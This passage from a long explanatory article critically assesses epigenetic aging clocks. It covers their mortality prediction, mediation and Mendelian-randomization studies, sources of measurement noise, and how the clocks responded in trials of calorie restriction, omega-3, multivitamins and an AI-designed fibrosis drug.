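The best evidence for aging clocks is that they predict death, and the later generations predict it well. *Physiological health Age (PhysAge)* (Arpawong, Hernandez and colleagues, 2025) followed 1,588 older Americans for an average of 5.3 years. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with a 58% higher death rate for GrimAge2 (an updated GrimAge), 49% for DunedinPACE and 26% for PhenoAge, after adjusting for age, sex, ethnicity and white blood cell counts. *Association between pace of aging estimated from blood DNA methylation* (2026) reports that GrimAge2 was also the strongest predictor of death among four measures in the Norwegian HUNT study. The four measures correlated only weakly to moderately with one another, so a person can score badly on one and well on another.

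Arpawong and colleagues also used methylation to estimate eight clinical measurements, such as lung function and C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation. Seven of the eight estimates predicted death more strongly than the measurements themselves. One suggested reason is that methylation reflects years of exposure, while a blood test measures the level on one day. This helps with forecasting, but the estimates had an average correlation of only 0.44 with the measurements, so they probably reflect other things too. A drug that lowers C-reactive protein may therefore not lower its methylation estimate.

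### Changes in the same person

A single clock reading might reflect only differences fixed early in life. *Longitudinal changes in epigenetic clocks predict survival in the InCHIANTI cohort* therefore measured methylation two or three times in 699 Italian adults between 1998 and 2013. It followed them for up to 24 years, and 396 died. The table gives hazard ratios for death per standard deviation of the first reading and of the yearly change, each from a separate model.

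| Clock | First reading only | Yearly change only |
|---|---|---|
| Horvath | 1.06 | 0.99 |
| Hannum | 1.12 | 1.10 |
| PhenoAge | 1.22 | 1.12 |
| GrimAge | 1.38 | 1.01 |
| DunedinPACE | 1.23 | 1.02 |

The yearly change in GrimAge or DunedinPACE had almost no relation to death on its own. When the model also included the first reading, faster rises in most of the clocks predicted death.

The researchers suggest that regression to the mean explains part of the difference. Suppose a woman's clock would read 70 without measurement error, but her first test reads 73. Nine years later the clock correctly reads 76, so she seems to have gained three years instead of six. An error that makes the first reading too high also makes the measured rise too small. Because people with high first readings die earlier on average, a model that doesn't account for the first reading understates the link between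 fast rises and death.

The adjusted result is weaker evidence about change than it sounds. Let R₁ and R₂ be two readings taken *t* years apart, and let *b*₁ and *b*₂ be the weights that the model gives to the first reading and the yearly change. Then

*b*₁R₁ + *b*₂(R₂ − R₁)/*t* = (*b*₁ − *b*₂/*t*)R₁ + (*b*₂/*t*)R₂

Among people with the same first reading and the same number of years between samples, a faster rise simply means a higher second reading. The second reading would add information even if the underlying trait never changed, because the first reading contains error. Laboratory noise probably doesn't fully explain the link between faster rises and death, since less noisy versions of the clocks gave very similar results. Follow-up also began at the first interview, although some samples were taken up to 15 years later, so the study doesn't directly show how well a rise seen today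 predicts later deaths.

Even if the changes are real and predict death, an illness that develops between the tests could cause both the change and the death. Comparing a person with their earlier self removes the influence of constant factors, such as genes, but not of a new illness. For example, when someone's kidneys begin to fail, a protein called cystatin C builds up in the blood. GrimAge includes a methylation estimate of that protein, so kidney disease can raise the clock and also kill the patient. In InCHIANTI, rises in the methylation estimates of cystatin C and three other proteins did predict death.

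The results hardly changed when the researchers adjusted for a score that combines smoking, exercise, weight, diet, cholesterol, blood pressure and blood sugar. But that score leaves out most illnesses, including cancer. A rise in someone's clock reading can be a good warning that their health is getting worse without showing what would happen if a treatment reversed the rise.

### How much of smoking's harm runs through a clock

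Mediation analysis tries to divide an effect into the part that passes through some intermediate step and the part that doesn't. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Epigenetic clocks as mediators of health behaviors and mortality*, applied it to 2,532 Americans aged 50 or over. They estimated how smoking related to GrimAge2, and then how smoking and GrimAge2 together related to survival. The part of the association that ran through the clock was 127.1 on the model's scale of survival time, and the rest was 41.7. (The published table appears to have these two labels swapped.) The clock's share was therefore

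127.1 / (127.1 + 41.7) ≈ 75%

with a confidence interval from 48% to 98%. The share was 30% for DunedinPoAm, the forerunner of DunedinPACE, and 10% for PhenoAge.

GrimAge2 includes a methylation estimate of how much a person has smoked, and an accurate record of smoking will look like a mediator between smoking and death even if it has no effect of its own. So even if GrimAge2 appears to mediate most of the effect, that doesn't show that smoking kills mostly by speeding up aging, or that lowering GrimAge2 would undo most of the harm.

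Smokers' stained fingers illustrate why. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people who never smoked, 10% die. In a second group of 500 light smokers and 500 heavy smokers, 20% of the light smokers and 40% of the heavy smokers die, so the death rate among all smokers is 30%. A tenth of the light smokers and nine tenths of the heavy smokers have yellow fingers. Among smokers with clean fingers, who are mostly light smokers, 22% die. The gap between smokers and nonsmokers is 20 percentage points overall but only 12 among people with clean fingers, so a mediation analysis would attribute 40% of smoking's effect to the stains, even though scrubbing them off would save nobody. The stains seem to matter because they indicate how much people smoked, which the labels "smoker" and "nonsmoker" don't record.

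Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the high share fits the clock's design. They also describe the smoking result as an effect of quitting, although they compared never-smokers with regular smokers and did not follow anyone through quitting. Some of their other figures are doubtful. For example, the estimated share through GrimAge2 for a measure of waist size is 89%, outside its confidence interval of 34% to 86%.

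### Using genes to test whether clocks cause disease

Mendelian randomization uses inherited differences as a natural experiment, as in the PCSK9 study of LDL cholesterol described earlier. Parents pass on gene variants more or less at random. If a variant raises a clock, and the clock causes a disease, carriers should get the disease more often. The estimate is a ratio:

effect of clock on disease = effect of variant on disease / effect of variant on clock

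If each copy of a genetic variant raises a clock's reading by 0.2 years and the odds of a disease by 2%, then a one-year rise, which is five times as large, should raise the odds by about 10% (1.02⁵ ≈ 1.10). Researchers usually average such estimates over several variants and give more weight to the precise ones.

Morales Berstein, McCartney and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing the causal role of epigenetic clocks*, list the three assumptions behind the method:

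- The variants really do affect the clock.
- Nothing else, such as ancestry, explains why carriers differ in disease.
- The variants affect the disease only through the clock.

The assumption that variants act only through the clock is particularly hard to justify here. A clock is a weighted sum of methylation levels, so a variant can't act on it directly. The variant has to change something in the body that alters methylation, and that change may affect health independently of the clock.

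McCartney, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Genome-wide association studies identify 137 genetic loci for DNA methylation biomarkers*, searched for such variants in more than 40,000 people and ran the test in both directions. Among people of European ancestry, a genetic tendency toward a body mass index one standard deviation higher raised GrimAge by 0.76 years. Smoking raised it by 3.42 years, though only two of their methods supported that result. They regard these findings as positive controls, effects the method should detect, because GrimAge includes methylation estimates of smoking and of leptin, a hormone made by fat tissue.

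One genetic study found little evidence that higher clock readings cause disease or shorten life. Yet genetic variants associated with a higher GrimAge also tended to be associated with having a father who died younger (a genetic correlation of −0.64 with the father's age at death). Variants that encourage smoking could produce this correlation even if GrimAge itself has no effect on lifespan, because smoking both raises GrimAge and shortens life.

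Morales Berstein and colleagues used the same genetic data to test four clocks against five cancers. Of the 20 combinations, only GrimAge and colorectal cancer passed their correction for multiple testing. Each extra year of GrimAge multiplied the odds of colorectal cancer by 1.12 (confidence interval 1.04 to 1.20). But this estimate comes from only four genetic variants, together explaining 0.47% of the differences in GrimAge between people. A method that allows for variants affecting the clock and the cancer through a shared cause gave an odds ratio of 1.00. The colorectal result might be real, but it is weak evidence for using GrimAge as a treatment target.

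The result for lung cancer is more informative. McCartney and colleagues found that three of the four genetic regions linked to GrimAge overlap with variants that alter smoking-related methylation sites. These variants may act much like the drug imagined earlier, which changes the methylation marks of smoking without changing how much anyone smokes. Each extra year of GrimAge from these variants multiplied the odds of lung cancer by 1.00 (interval 0.91 to 1.09). Regular smokers in Chen and colleagues' data had GrimAge2 readings about ten years higher than never-smokers, and smokers get lung cancer at roughly 15 times the rate. If a higher GrimAge itself caused that extra risk, each year would multiply the odds by about 1.3. The genetic result makes that very unlikely, assuming the variants are valid instruments.

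*A generator-matrix model quantifies the limited contribution of measured biomarkers* (Tanigawa and Iwaki, 2026) used genetic data to test whether two of the proteins behind GrimAge, cystatin C and GDF15, affected how long the parents of 389,166 British people lived. It found no effect of either, although rises in the methylation estimates of both had predicted death in InCHIANTI. The same method detected harm from lipoprotein(a), a known cause of heart disease, and a small benefit from higher levels of a receptor involved in inflammation. The test could rule out effects of cystatin C and GDF15 as large as lipoprotein(a)'s, but not effects as small as the receptor's.

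Tanigawa and Iwaki compare aging measures to a thermometer, since cooling the thermometer doesn't cure a fever. But a doctor can still use a thermometer to see whether an antibiotic is working, because the drug lowers the temperature by killing the bacteria. Similarly, a clock can be a useful surrogate without causing disease, but it must respond to treatments for the right reason. Genetic studies of variants that shift the clock can't show whether it responds to a particular drug for that reason.

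### DamAge and AdaptAge

Genetic evidence can also help choose the sites for a clock. Ying, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Causality-Enriched Epigenetic Age Uncouples Damage and Adaptation*, used Mendelian randomization to test whether each of 420,509 methylation sites affects eight outcomes, including lifespan, frailty and years free of major disease. For each outcome, more than 6,000 sites passed a strict correction for multiple testing. They then found that, for over half of these sites, the same genetic variant seemed to affect both methylation and the outcome.

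Seven existing clocks, including Horvath's, PhenoAge, GrimAge and DunedinPACE, contained no more of these apparently causal sites than expected by chance. The size of a site's effect on health was also not clearly related to how much its methylation changed with age.

Ying and colleagues classified each site by combining the genetic estimate of how its methylation affects lifespan with how that methylation usually changes in old age. If more methylation at a site lengthens life, a fall with age counts as damage and a rise counts as a protective adaptation, and the labels are reversed if more methylation shortens life. Damaging and protective changes were about equally common, although their combined effect was harmful. A clock that mixes the two can therefore have the problem described earlier for white cells, where suppressing a protective response improves the score.

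The researchers built separate clocks for damaging and protective changes: DamAge, which uses 1,090 sites, and AdaptAge, which uses 1,000. Both are elastic nets trained to predict chronological age from 2,664 blood samples, with a smaller penalty for sites that have stronger genetic support. As expected, in two American cohorts with 4,651 people, those with higher DamAge for their age died sooner, and those with higher AdaptAge died later. The correlation between the two was only 0.14.

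DamAge predicted death about as well as PhenoAge, but the comparison probably favors DamAge slightly, because Ying and colleagues chose the weight of the genetic evidence partly by testing which setting best predicted death in the same cohorts used for the comparison. Brigham and Women's Hospital discloses that two of the researchers are inventors on a related patent application.

A comparison of skin samples is better evidence for the idea. Sunlight damages skin, yet Horvath's clock, Hannum and colleagues' clock and DunedinPACE all gave lower readings for sun-exposed outer skin than for protected skin from adults over 60. DamAge correctly gave higher readings for the exposed skin. There were only ten samples of each kind, and most of these clocks were designed for blood, but the comparison shows that a clock can give younger readings for damaged tissue.

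The genetic evidence for the sites has several weaknesses. Neighboring sites tend to gain or lose methylation together, so a variant that appears to act through one site may be acting through any site in the region. Ying and colleagues checked this with mutations that destroy a single site. The effects estimated this way correlated at 0.4 with the original estimates, which suggests that some sites matter individually and others only mark an important region. A variant could also change a gene's activity directly and alter nearby methylation as a by-product. Showing that one variant affects both the methylation and the outcome also doesn't establish which came first.

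The method also assumes that methylation has a linear effect on health. It relies on blood from people of European ancestry and, as with LDL, measures the effect of lifelong differences. Some sites may look protective only because people without the protective pattern died before anyone could sample them.

Even if a site in DamAge is causal, the score as a whole may not be. Genetics helped choose the sites, but their final weights come from predicting age. A drug could lower DamAge mainly through sites that have large weights but small effects on health.

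Researchers don't yet agree on how to interpret AdaptAge, so the same change could count as a success in one paper and a failure in another. Ying and colleagues treat a high value as protective. *Epigenetic and microbiome responses to greens supplementation in obese older adults*, a 2026 trial, suggests that a fall may reflect a better capacity to adapt to stress and that a rise may mean more stress.

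### Cell mix and short-term stress

A change in the mix of white blood cells can shift measured methylation at many sites at once. Suppose a site is methylated in 80% of neutrophils, the white cells that respond first to infection, and in 40% of all other white cells. If neutrophils make up 60% of the white cells, measured methylation at the site is 64%. If an infection raises their share to 70%, the measurement rises to 68%, though methylation hasn't changed in any cell.

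The genetic data support this concern. McCartney and colleagues found that a genetic tendency toward a lower share of lymphocytes, another type of white cell, raised scores on GrimAge and on the clock by Hannum and colleagues. They found no such effect of lymphocyte count on a version of Horvath's clock that removes estimated differences in cell mix. But cell mix can't be the only reason clocks predict death, because Arpawong and colleagues still found strong associations after adjusting for white cell counts.

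Consumer tests can make the problem worse. Horvath told The Scientist that saliva is about 65% immune cells and 35% cheek-lining cells, so a clock trained on blood can make substantial errors when companies apply it to saliva without a correction.

Acute stress also changes clock readings. *When to Trust Epigenetic Clocks*, an October 2024 preprint, compared readings before and after major surgery, and before and after radiotherapy and chemotherapy. PhenoAge, GrimAge and both Dunedin measures rose in each case. The researchers use these events as positive controls, reasoning that a clock that detects aging should respond to something that raises the risk of death. However, the surgery group included people having planned hip replacements, who are unlikely to have aged several years in any lasting sense. An earlier study cited in the preprint found that clock increases after surgery, pregnancy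 and severe COVID-19 were reversible. Surgery also tends to raise neutrophils and lower the share of lymphocytes, so part of the rise may come from a change in the mix of blood cells.

### False alarms and less noisy clocks

The preprint is mainly about false positives. It applies 12 clocks or versions of clocks to six studies of acupuncture, supplements, exercise, and diet and lifestyle. In five of the six, exactly one clock changed significantly. It was always a clock trained on chronological age, and in three of the studies the change was an increase. Four of the five results were no longer significant after correction for the number of clocks tested, and the studies with control groups showed no significant changes relative to those groups.

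Chance could produce much of this. With 12 independent tests at the usual 5% threshold, the probability of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. Clocks overlap, so their tests aren't independent and the real figure is lower. Even so, researchers who try several clocks and publish only the one that changed will often report an effect that isn't there. The preprint recommends testing a range of clocks and trusting changes that appear in several of them. This guards against errors in a single clock, but not against errors that clocks share, such as those an infection causes.

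One remedy for random error is to rebuild the clocks from principal components. Researchers first find broad patterns in which many thousands of sites rise and fall together, then train the clock on those patterns instead of on a few hundred individual sites. An error at one site then hardly affects the result. The principal-component version of the same clock did not confirm the change in any of the five cases.

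The principal-component versions can't remove changes that are real but temporary, because a shift in cell mix is itself a broad pattern across many sites. After surgery, these versions of Horvath's clock and Hannum and colleagues' clock rose, although the originals did not. *Short-Term Stresses May Undermine Clock Results*, a report on later research, reports that most clocks give nearly the same result for the same sample when laboratories handle samples consistently. The researchers found no relation between this consistency and how stable a clock stays when a person's circumstances change for a short time.

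Changes in equipment are another source of error. According to Arpawong and colleagues, the newest version of the standard methylation chip lacks 183 of GrimAge's 1,030 sites and 29 of DunedinPACE's 173. Nobody had yet established how much this affects the scores, so a before-and-after comparison that uses both old and new versions of the chip is hard to interpret.

### The smallest change two tests can establish

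Published figures allow a rough estimate of how far one person's reading has to move before noise becomes an unlikely explanation. If SD is the spread of readings between people and ICC is the intraclass correlation between repeated measurements, the standard error of one reading is SD × √(1 − ICC). Comparing two readings involves two such errors, so the smallest change that stands out at the usual 95% level is

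1.96 × √2 × SD × √(1 − ICC)

Belsky and colleagues found an ICC of 0.96 for DunedinPACE, and the standard deviation among Arpawong and colleagues' participants was 0.15. The threshold is therefore 1.96 × 1.41 × 0.15 × 0.2, or about 0.08, so a person who starts at the average of 1.03 would have to fall to about 0.95. In InCHIANTI, where scores varied less, the threshold is 0.07. Both thresholds are too low for practical use because the ICC comes from measuring the same blood twice, which leaves out variation between blood draws.

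For clocks that report years, a change between two readings must exceed about 2.8 times the standard error of a single reading to be distinguished from measurement error. If that standard error is one year, a change of less than 2.8 years could be measurement error. *When to Trust Epigenetic Clocks* notes that the original clocks can give results several years apart when the same person is retested, and cites a finding that readings may vary by as much as two years within a day. Someone who tests in the morning before a diet and in the afternoon after it could therefore appear two years younger even if the diet had no effect.

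Showing that a treatment caused the change is harder still, because untreated people also change at different rates. In InCHIANTI, GrimAge rose by an average of 0.69 years per calendar year, with a standard deviation of 0.28. Over nine years, that is an average rise of 6.2 years, and 95% of people would fall within 4.9 years of that average if the changes are roughly normally distributed. One person's GrimAge would therefore have to end up about five years lower than expected to look unusual, and their PhenoAge nearly nine years lower.

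Trials can detect much smaller effects, because random errors largely cancel in an average. If laboratory noise were the only source of error, a trial with 100 treated people and 100 controls, each tested twice, could detect a difference in DunedinPACE of about 0.012, roughly a seventh of the threshold for one person. An individual could halve that threshold by taking four tests before a treatment and four after it, but only if the errors were independent. Four samples taken during the same cold would not meet that condition, because they would all be wrong in the same direction.

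## Human trials that used clocks to judge treatments

Researchers have measured clocks before and after dozens of diets, drugs, supplements and medical procedures. Sehgal, Borrus and colleagues (2026), in *Responsiveness of epigenetic aging biomarkers to longevity interventions in humans*, gathered 51 of these studies, with 3,128 blood samples, in a database called TranslAGE. Earlier teams had each picked their own clocks, so when two studies of a treatment got different results, the difference could have come from the choice of clocks. Sehgal's team calculated the same 16 methylation clocks for every study.

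### How often clocks fall after treatment

The researchers compared each participant's readings before and after treatment. They removed the part of each reading that age predicts and expressed the change in standard deviations. Across all studies and clocks, readings fell by an average of 0.06 standard deviations, or about three to four months for clocks that report years. Medicines lowered readings by 0.09 on average and lifestyle changes by 0.04, while supplements and medical procedures made no clear difference. In nine other data sets, events thought to speed up aging raised readings by 0.14.

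Across the 16 clocks combined, 19 of the 51 interventions lowered epigenetic age, 5 raised it and 26 had no significant effect. These counts leave out one intervention. DunedinPACE fell significantly after 16 interventions and rose after one. Clocks trained on chronological age rose or fell after a few interventions, with no clear trend.

The count of 19 to 5 is less solid than it looks. For each intervention, the researchers took the 16 average changes, one per clock, and tested whether those 16 numbers differed from zero. That treats the clocks as separate pieces of evidence, although they all use the same blood samples. Suppose 25 people take a useless pill, and each person's readings drift by about 0.5 standard deviations between tests because of colds and other temporary influences that move all the clocks together. The average drift of the group will be at least 0.1 in one direction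 or the other about a third of the time. If the 16 clocks then average −0.10 and scatter around that value by 0.10, the test statistic is

t = 0.10 / (0.10 / √16) = 4

This would count as highly significant, and adding more clocks of the same kind would make it more so. The researchers corrected for multiple testing, which reduced the 19 to 13 and the 5 to 3, but that correction can't fix p-values that were too small to begin with.

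Still, clock readings probably did tend to fall. Random drift should raise them as often as it lowers them, and if each of the 24 significant results were equally likely to go either way, a split as uneven as 19 to 5 would occur less than 1% of the time. The DunedinPACE count also avoids the problem, because each of its tests compared participants instead of clocks.

It is harder to say that the treatments lowered the clock scores. A before-and-after comparison has no untreated group, and people who join a health study may also start walking more or drinking less. In the ten studies of people with a disease, a version of PhenoAge fell by 0.32 standard deviations, while in the 41 studies of healthy people no clock's average fall remained significant after correction for multiple testing. Sehgal and colleagues suggest that sick people have more room to improve. But patients also tend to join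 a study when their illness is bad, and many would have improved somewhat without the treatment. The researchers found no significant change in four control data sets, but these can't replace a control group in each study.

### Judging clocks by treatments that may not work

To find the most responsive clocks, the researchers pooled all the interventions and looked for clocks whose readings fell. They reasoned that every intervention in the database aimed at healthier aging, so a good clock should show a decrease. But a study could enter the database even if its treatment was only hypothesized to extend healthy life. The collection includes a follistatin gene therapy tested through a clinic in Honduras, transfusions of umbilical cord blood, and an essential oil. If half of the treatments do nothing, an accurate clock should show no change for that half, and a clock that fell after every treatment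 would wrongly rank highest.

Quitting smoking is a useful test of the clocks because few changes have better evidence for lengthening life. Of the five later-generation clocks that the researchers single out as both reliable and responsive, only SystemsAge fell significantly after people quit. Two of the five fell after cord blood transfusions, and none fell after gastric bypass surgery. Ranking treatments by how many of these clocks they lowered would therefore place cord blood transfusions above quitting smoking.

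The smoking study may have been too small or too short to show a change in the other clocks. Sehgal and colleagues suggest instead that some treatments act on particular organs. SystemsAge has separate scores for 11 body systems, and the lung score fell the most after people quit smoking, which makes biological sense. But with 11 scores, researchers can also find a plausible fall after many useless treatments, unless they name the organ in advance.

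The choice of clock also affects whether drugs or lifestyle interventions look better. GrimAge2 fell after 8 of 14 drug treatments but only one of 15 lifestyle interventions, whereas DunedinPACE fell after 8 of the 15 lifestyle interventions and fewer of the drug treatments. Most interventions lowered both DamAge and AdaptAge, which are built from apparently harmful and apparently protective changes, respectively. The researchers interpret this as a general slowdown of biological change, but if AdaptAge tracks protection, lowering it may not be beneficial.

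### Agreement between clocks and between studies

Sehgal and colleagues propose two rules for recognizing a genuine effect:

- Within a study, clocks of the same generation should change in the same direction and by about the same amount.
- A second study of the same treatment should change the same clocks.

Drugs that block TNF, a protein that drives inflammation, met both rules in patients with arthritis or inflammatory bowel disease. Two versions of the Mediterranean diet also met both rules in healthy people. Senolytics, which are meant to clear out worn-out cells, did badly in five studies because different clocks gave conflicting results within a study, and one clock's readings moved in opposite directions in different studies.

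Repeating a study in new people protects well against chance, but neither rule excludes an error that the clocks share and that recurs in every study. The TNF result could reflect such an error. GrimAge2 includes a methylation estimate of C-reactive protein, which rises with inflammation, so its score should fall when a drug reduces the inflammation in someone's arthritis, whether or not the person is aging more slowly. The researchers found that most responsive clocks stayed responsive after they adjusted for the estimated mix of blood cells, so a change in that mix is a less likely explanation. They acknowledge that falls in the later clocks may reflect less inflammation rather than slower aging.

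DunedinPACE never moved in the opposite direction from most of the other clocks that changed. In 17.6% of the interventions where it changed, however, it was the only clock that did. The researchers say these cases could be false positives, or DunedinPACE could be the most sensitive clock. Clock data alone can't show which explanation is correct.

TruDiagnostic, which sells clock tests, supplied the database's private data, including samples from clients of a medical practice who were taking semaglutide. At least three of the paper's authors have worked for the company, and others designed clocks that the paper recommends, including SystemsAge. DunedinPACE came from another group, but TruDiagnostic holds a license to it. These commercial ties don't make the findings wrong, and private data can help because they may include disappointing results that nobody would have published. But outsiders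 need the company's permission to check the private data.

### Three large randomized trials

Randomized trials remove most of the doubt about whether the treatment changed the clock. CALERIE tested calorie restriction in 220 healthy, non-obese American adults with an average age of 38. It randomly assigned 145 of them to cut their calories by 25% for two years and 75 to eat as they liked. The dieters cut their calories by about 12% on average.

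Waziry, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Effect of long-term caloric restriction on DNA methylation measures of biological aging*, later calculated clocks from the stored blood of 197 participants. Their main measures were PhenoAge, GrimAge and DunedinPACE, with a strict significance threshold of 0.005. Compared with the control group, DunedinPACE fell by 0.29 standard deviations after one year and 0.25 after two, which means a 2–3% slower pace of aging. PhenoAge and GrimAge did not differ between the groups. Waziry (2022), in *DOES CALORIC RESTRICTION SLOW THE PROCESS OF BIOLOGICAL AGING?*, a conference abstract covering six measures, reported that some clocks rose relative to the control group, though not significantly.

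DunedinPACE fell more in people who cut their calories by more than 10% (0.33 standard deviations at both times) than in people who cut less (0.19 and then 0.14). This supports the idea that eating less lowered the score, although people who stick to a diet may differ in other ways. It is less clear why only this clock fell. Waziry and colleagues suggest that PhenoAge and GrimAge measure damage built up over a lifetime, which two years of dieting may hardly affect, while DunedinPACE measures how fast damage is accumulating now. The fall may also partly reflect weight loss, since the 19 markers behind DunedinPACE include body mass index, waist-to-hip ratio and leptin.

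DO-HEALTH tested three treatments in 2,157 generally healthy Europeans aged 70 or over: 2,000 units of vitamin D a day, 1 gram of omega-3 fatty acids a day, and half an hour of strength exercises at home three times a week. Participants received none, one, two or all three for three years. *Individual and additive effects of vitamin D, omega-3 and exercise* covers 777 of the Swiss participants. Omega-3 lowered PhenoAge by 0.16 standard deviations, DunedinPACE by 0.17 and GrimAge2 by 0.32, but did not lower GrimAge. Neither vitamin D nor exercise alone changed any clock, though both added to omega-3's effect on PhenoAge.

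These figures look similar to CALERIE's but are not directly comparable, because the DO-HEALTH researchers divided by the spread of the changes, while the CALERIE researchers divided by the spread of the readings before treatment. Omega-3 lowered DunedinPACE by about 1% and the two clocks that report years by roughly three to four months over three years. The GrimAge2 estimate is imprecise, with a confidence interval from 0.06 to 0.59. The treatments interacted on that clock, so the DO-HEALTH researchers compared single arms of about 100 people each. They did not correct for testing several clocks and looked for consistent patterns instead.

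In the COSMOS trial, older Americans took a daily multivitamin, a cocoa extract, both or neither. *Effects of daily multivitamin-multimineral and cocoa extract supplementation on epigenetic aging clocks* (2026) reports a planned analysis of five clocks over two years. Science Media Centre Spain's *Daily intake of a multivitamin supplement slightly slows biological ageing* (2026) summarizes the results for 958 participants with an average age of 70. The multivitamin slowed the rise of PhenoAge by 2.6 months and of GrimAge by 1.4 months. Nutrition Insight's *Daily multivitamins may slow biological aging, but experts are cautious* gives a range of 2.7 to 5.1 months, about twice as large, so the smaller figures are probably per year and the larger ones for the whole two years. Cocoa had no significant effect on any clock.

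| Treatment | People with clock data | Clocks that improved | Clocks that did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calorie restriction (CALERIE) | 197 | DunedinPACE | PhenoAge, GrimAge, Horvath, Hannum |
| Omega-3 (DO-HEALTH) | 777 | PhenoAge, GrimAge2, DunedinPACE | GrimAge, Horvath, Hannum |
| Multivitamin (COSMOS) | 958 | PhenoAge, GrimAge | DunedinPACE, Horvath, Hannum |
| Cocoa extract (COSMOS) | 958 | None | PhenoAge, GrimAge, DunedinPACE, Horvath, Hannum |

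No clock improved in all three trials. Calorie restriction would have looked ineffective if CALERIE's researchers had measured only GrimAge, as would the multivitamin if only DunedinPACE had been measured. If an improvement in any clock counts as success, three of the four treatments succeeded. *Turning back time* selects its studies by a similar standard. It lists treatments that researchers have reported to alter at least one of the newer clocks, so it can't show how often such treatments fail.

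The size of a clock's response is also hard to interpret. Fight Aging!'s *Dunedin Pace of Aging Clock Responds to Lifestyle Interventions* quotes the abstract of a randomized trial in overweight men aged 50 or over. After 12 weeks of exercise, dietary advice and a daily probiotic yogurt, DunedinPACE was 2.2% slower in the treated men and had hardly changed in the control group. In CALERIE, two years of calorie restriction slowed it by about the same amount, and the whole effect had appeared by the end of the first year. A quick drop that then levels off could mean that aging had settled at a slower pace, but a score that only reflected current diet and weight would follow the same pattern.

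### Whether health improved as well

Waziry and colleagues estimate from studies of untreated people that a 2–3% slower pace of aging corresponds to as much as 10–15% lower mortality. That figure applies to dieters only if a lower DunedinPACE score caused by calorie restriction predicts the same reduction. CALERIE couldn't test this because follow-up stopped when the diet did.

Dieters in CALERIE improved on ordinary measures of heart and metabolic health, but the researchers found that changes in DunedinPACE accounted for only small fractions of this improvement. Some biological-age scores built from standard blood tests responded more strongly than the methylation clock. *Nutritional Strategies for Selected MASLD Outcomes*, a review on liver disease, adds that telomeres, the protective ends of chromosomes, showed no overall difference between the groups over the two years. A clinic checking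 whether calorie restriction was helping someone might learn more from blood pressure and cholesterol than from the clock.

In DO-HEALTH, the clocks and the clinical results partly agree. Over three years, omega-3 reduced falls by 10% and infections by 13%, and all three treatments together reduced early frailty by 39% and invasive cancer by 61%. These figures make the trial look more successful than it was, because its main report, published in 2020, found no statistically significant benefit for any of its six primary outcomes, including infections. The clinical figures come from all 2,157 participants, not just the 777 with clock data. Even if every figure is right, one trial in which a clock and some outcomes improved together provides very little information about trial-level association.

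*Effects of cocoa extract supplementation on physical performance measures* reports that in COSMOS, neither cocoa extract nor a multivitamin reduced deaths from all causes, total cancers or the trial's combined cardiovascular outcome. Cocoa extract reduced cardiovascular deaths by 27% but left all five clocks unchanged. The multivitamin improved two clocks trained on mortality risk without reducing mortality, though it had some benefits for memory and thinking.

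This mismatch is not strong evidence against the clocks. The cardiovascular result for cocoa is one of several secondary findings and could be due to chance. And the multivitamin's effect on the clocks was too small for anyone to see in the death rate. If a fall of 5.1 months brought the full benefit suggested by PhenoAge's 4.5% higher death rate per year, the death rate would be multiplied by

1.045^(−5.1/12) ≈ 0.98

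To have an 80% chance of detecting a 2% reduction, a trial with two equal groups would need about

4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / (ln 0.98)² ≈ 77,000 deaths

A trial would need about 2,800 deaths to detect a 10% reduction in mortality, the lower end of the estimate for calorie restriction. It is therefore nearly impossible for a single trial to test whether a small change in a clock score lowers mortality. To learn whether lowering the score saves lives, researchers would need treatments that lower it much more, or the combined results of many large trials.

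Risk factors are easier to study than deaths. *Epigenetic Age Acceleration and Cardiometabolic Biomarkers in Response to Weight‐Loss Dietary Interventions* (Kou, Li and colleagues, 2025) used data from the MACRO trial, which compared low-carbohydrate and low-fat diets in people with obesity. Before the diets, DunedinPACE was associated with insulin, cholesterol, C-reactive protein and several other markers among 144 participants. But over the following year, people whose clocks improved more didn't have larger improvements in those markers, and changes in the clocks did not explain the benefits of losing weight. This was a weak test, because average DunedinPACE fell only from 1.00 to 0.99. Still, it shows how a clock can reflect differences between people but miss changes within them, which is the failure that Reich's decomposition describes.

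A small Spanish trial found something similar in frail people with an average age of about 80. Olaso‐Gonzalez, Millan‐Domingo and colleagues (2026), in *A Multidomain Lifestyle Intervention Is Associated With Improved Functional Trajectories*, gave 28 people supervised exercise and a nutritional supplement for six months, while 19 others received their usual care. The treated group became less frail, gripped harder and walked faster than the control group. Of five clocks, only PhenoAge improved significantly, and its p-value of 0.025 would not remain significant after a simple correction for five tests. FitAge, a clock designed to reflect physical fitness, did not change significantly, but with clock data on only 24 people, the trial could easily have missed a real change. Even so, a doctor would have learned more about the treatment from the patients' walking speed than from these clocks.

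Sehgal and colleagues wrote in August 2026 that it was still unclear whether short-term changes in clocks correspond to long-term improvements in disease or lifespan. They also noted that nobody had established how large a change in a clock must be to matter to a patient.

### An AI-designed drug and six protein clocks

Rentosertib is a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a lung-scarring disease with a median survival of three to four years. Insilico Medicine designed it with generative AI to block the enzyme TNIK. In a 12-week trial in China, 71 patients took a placebo or rentosertib at 30 mg once a day, 30 mg twice a day or 60 mg once a day. In September 2026, Insilico researchers published a further analysis in Nature Biotechnology that applied six protein clocks to blood from 42 of the patients.

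The Next Web's *Insilico says its AI-designed lung drug lowered biological age markers* reports that all six clocks gave younger readings for treated patients than for patients on placebo. The largest falls came at week 4 in patients who took 30 mg twice a day. On clocks trained to predict chronological age, their readings were 2.7 to 3.5 years lower than expected.

The chemist Michael Levitt told The Next Web that the agreement among the clocks was more convincing than the size of the effect, because "these models share neither their features nor their training data." A reviewer in Nature Biotechnology's *Peer Review File* disputed this kind of reasoning because the clocks share many input proteins and their designers trained them on similar outcomes. The six clocks also used the same blood samples, so anything unusual about those samples could affect them all.

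The researchers compared each regimen with placebo on six clocks at three times, and 21 of the 54 comparisons were significant. When the reviewer asked how many to expect by chance, they shuffled the patients' treatment labels many times and found an average of 0.15 significant results. This is a good way to answer the question because it preserves the overlap between clocks. However, overlapping clocks produce false positives in clusters, so the average can be near zero even if a few shuffles produce many significant results. It would be more useful to know how often shuffling produced 21 or more. Even so, the result makes it likely that rentosertib changed the proteins that the clocks use.

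### Who was tested, and for how long

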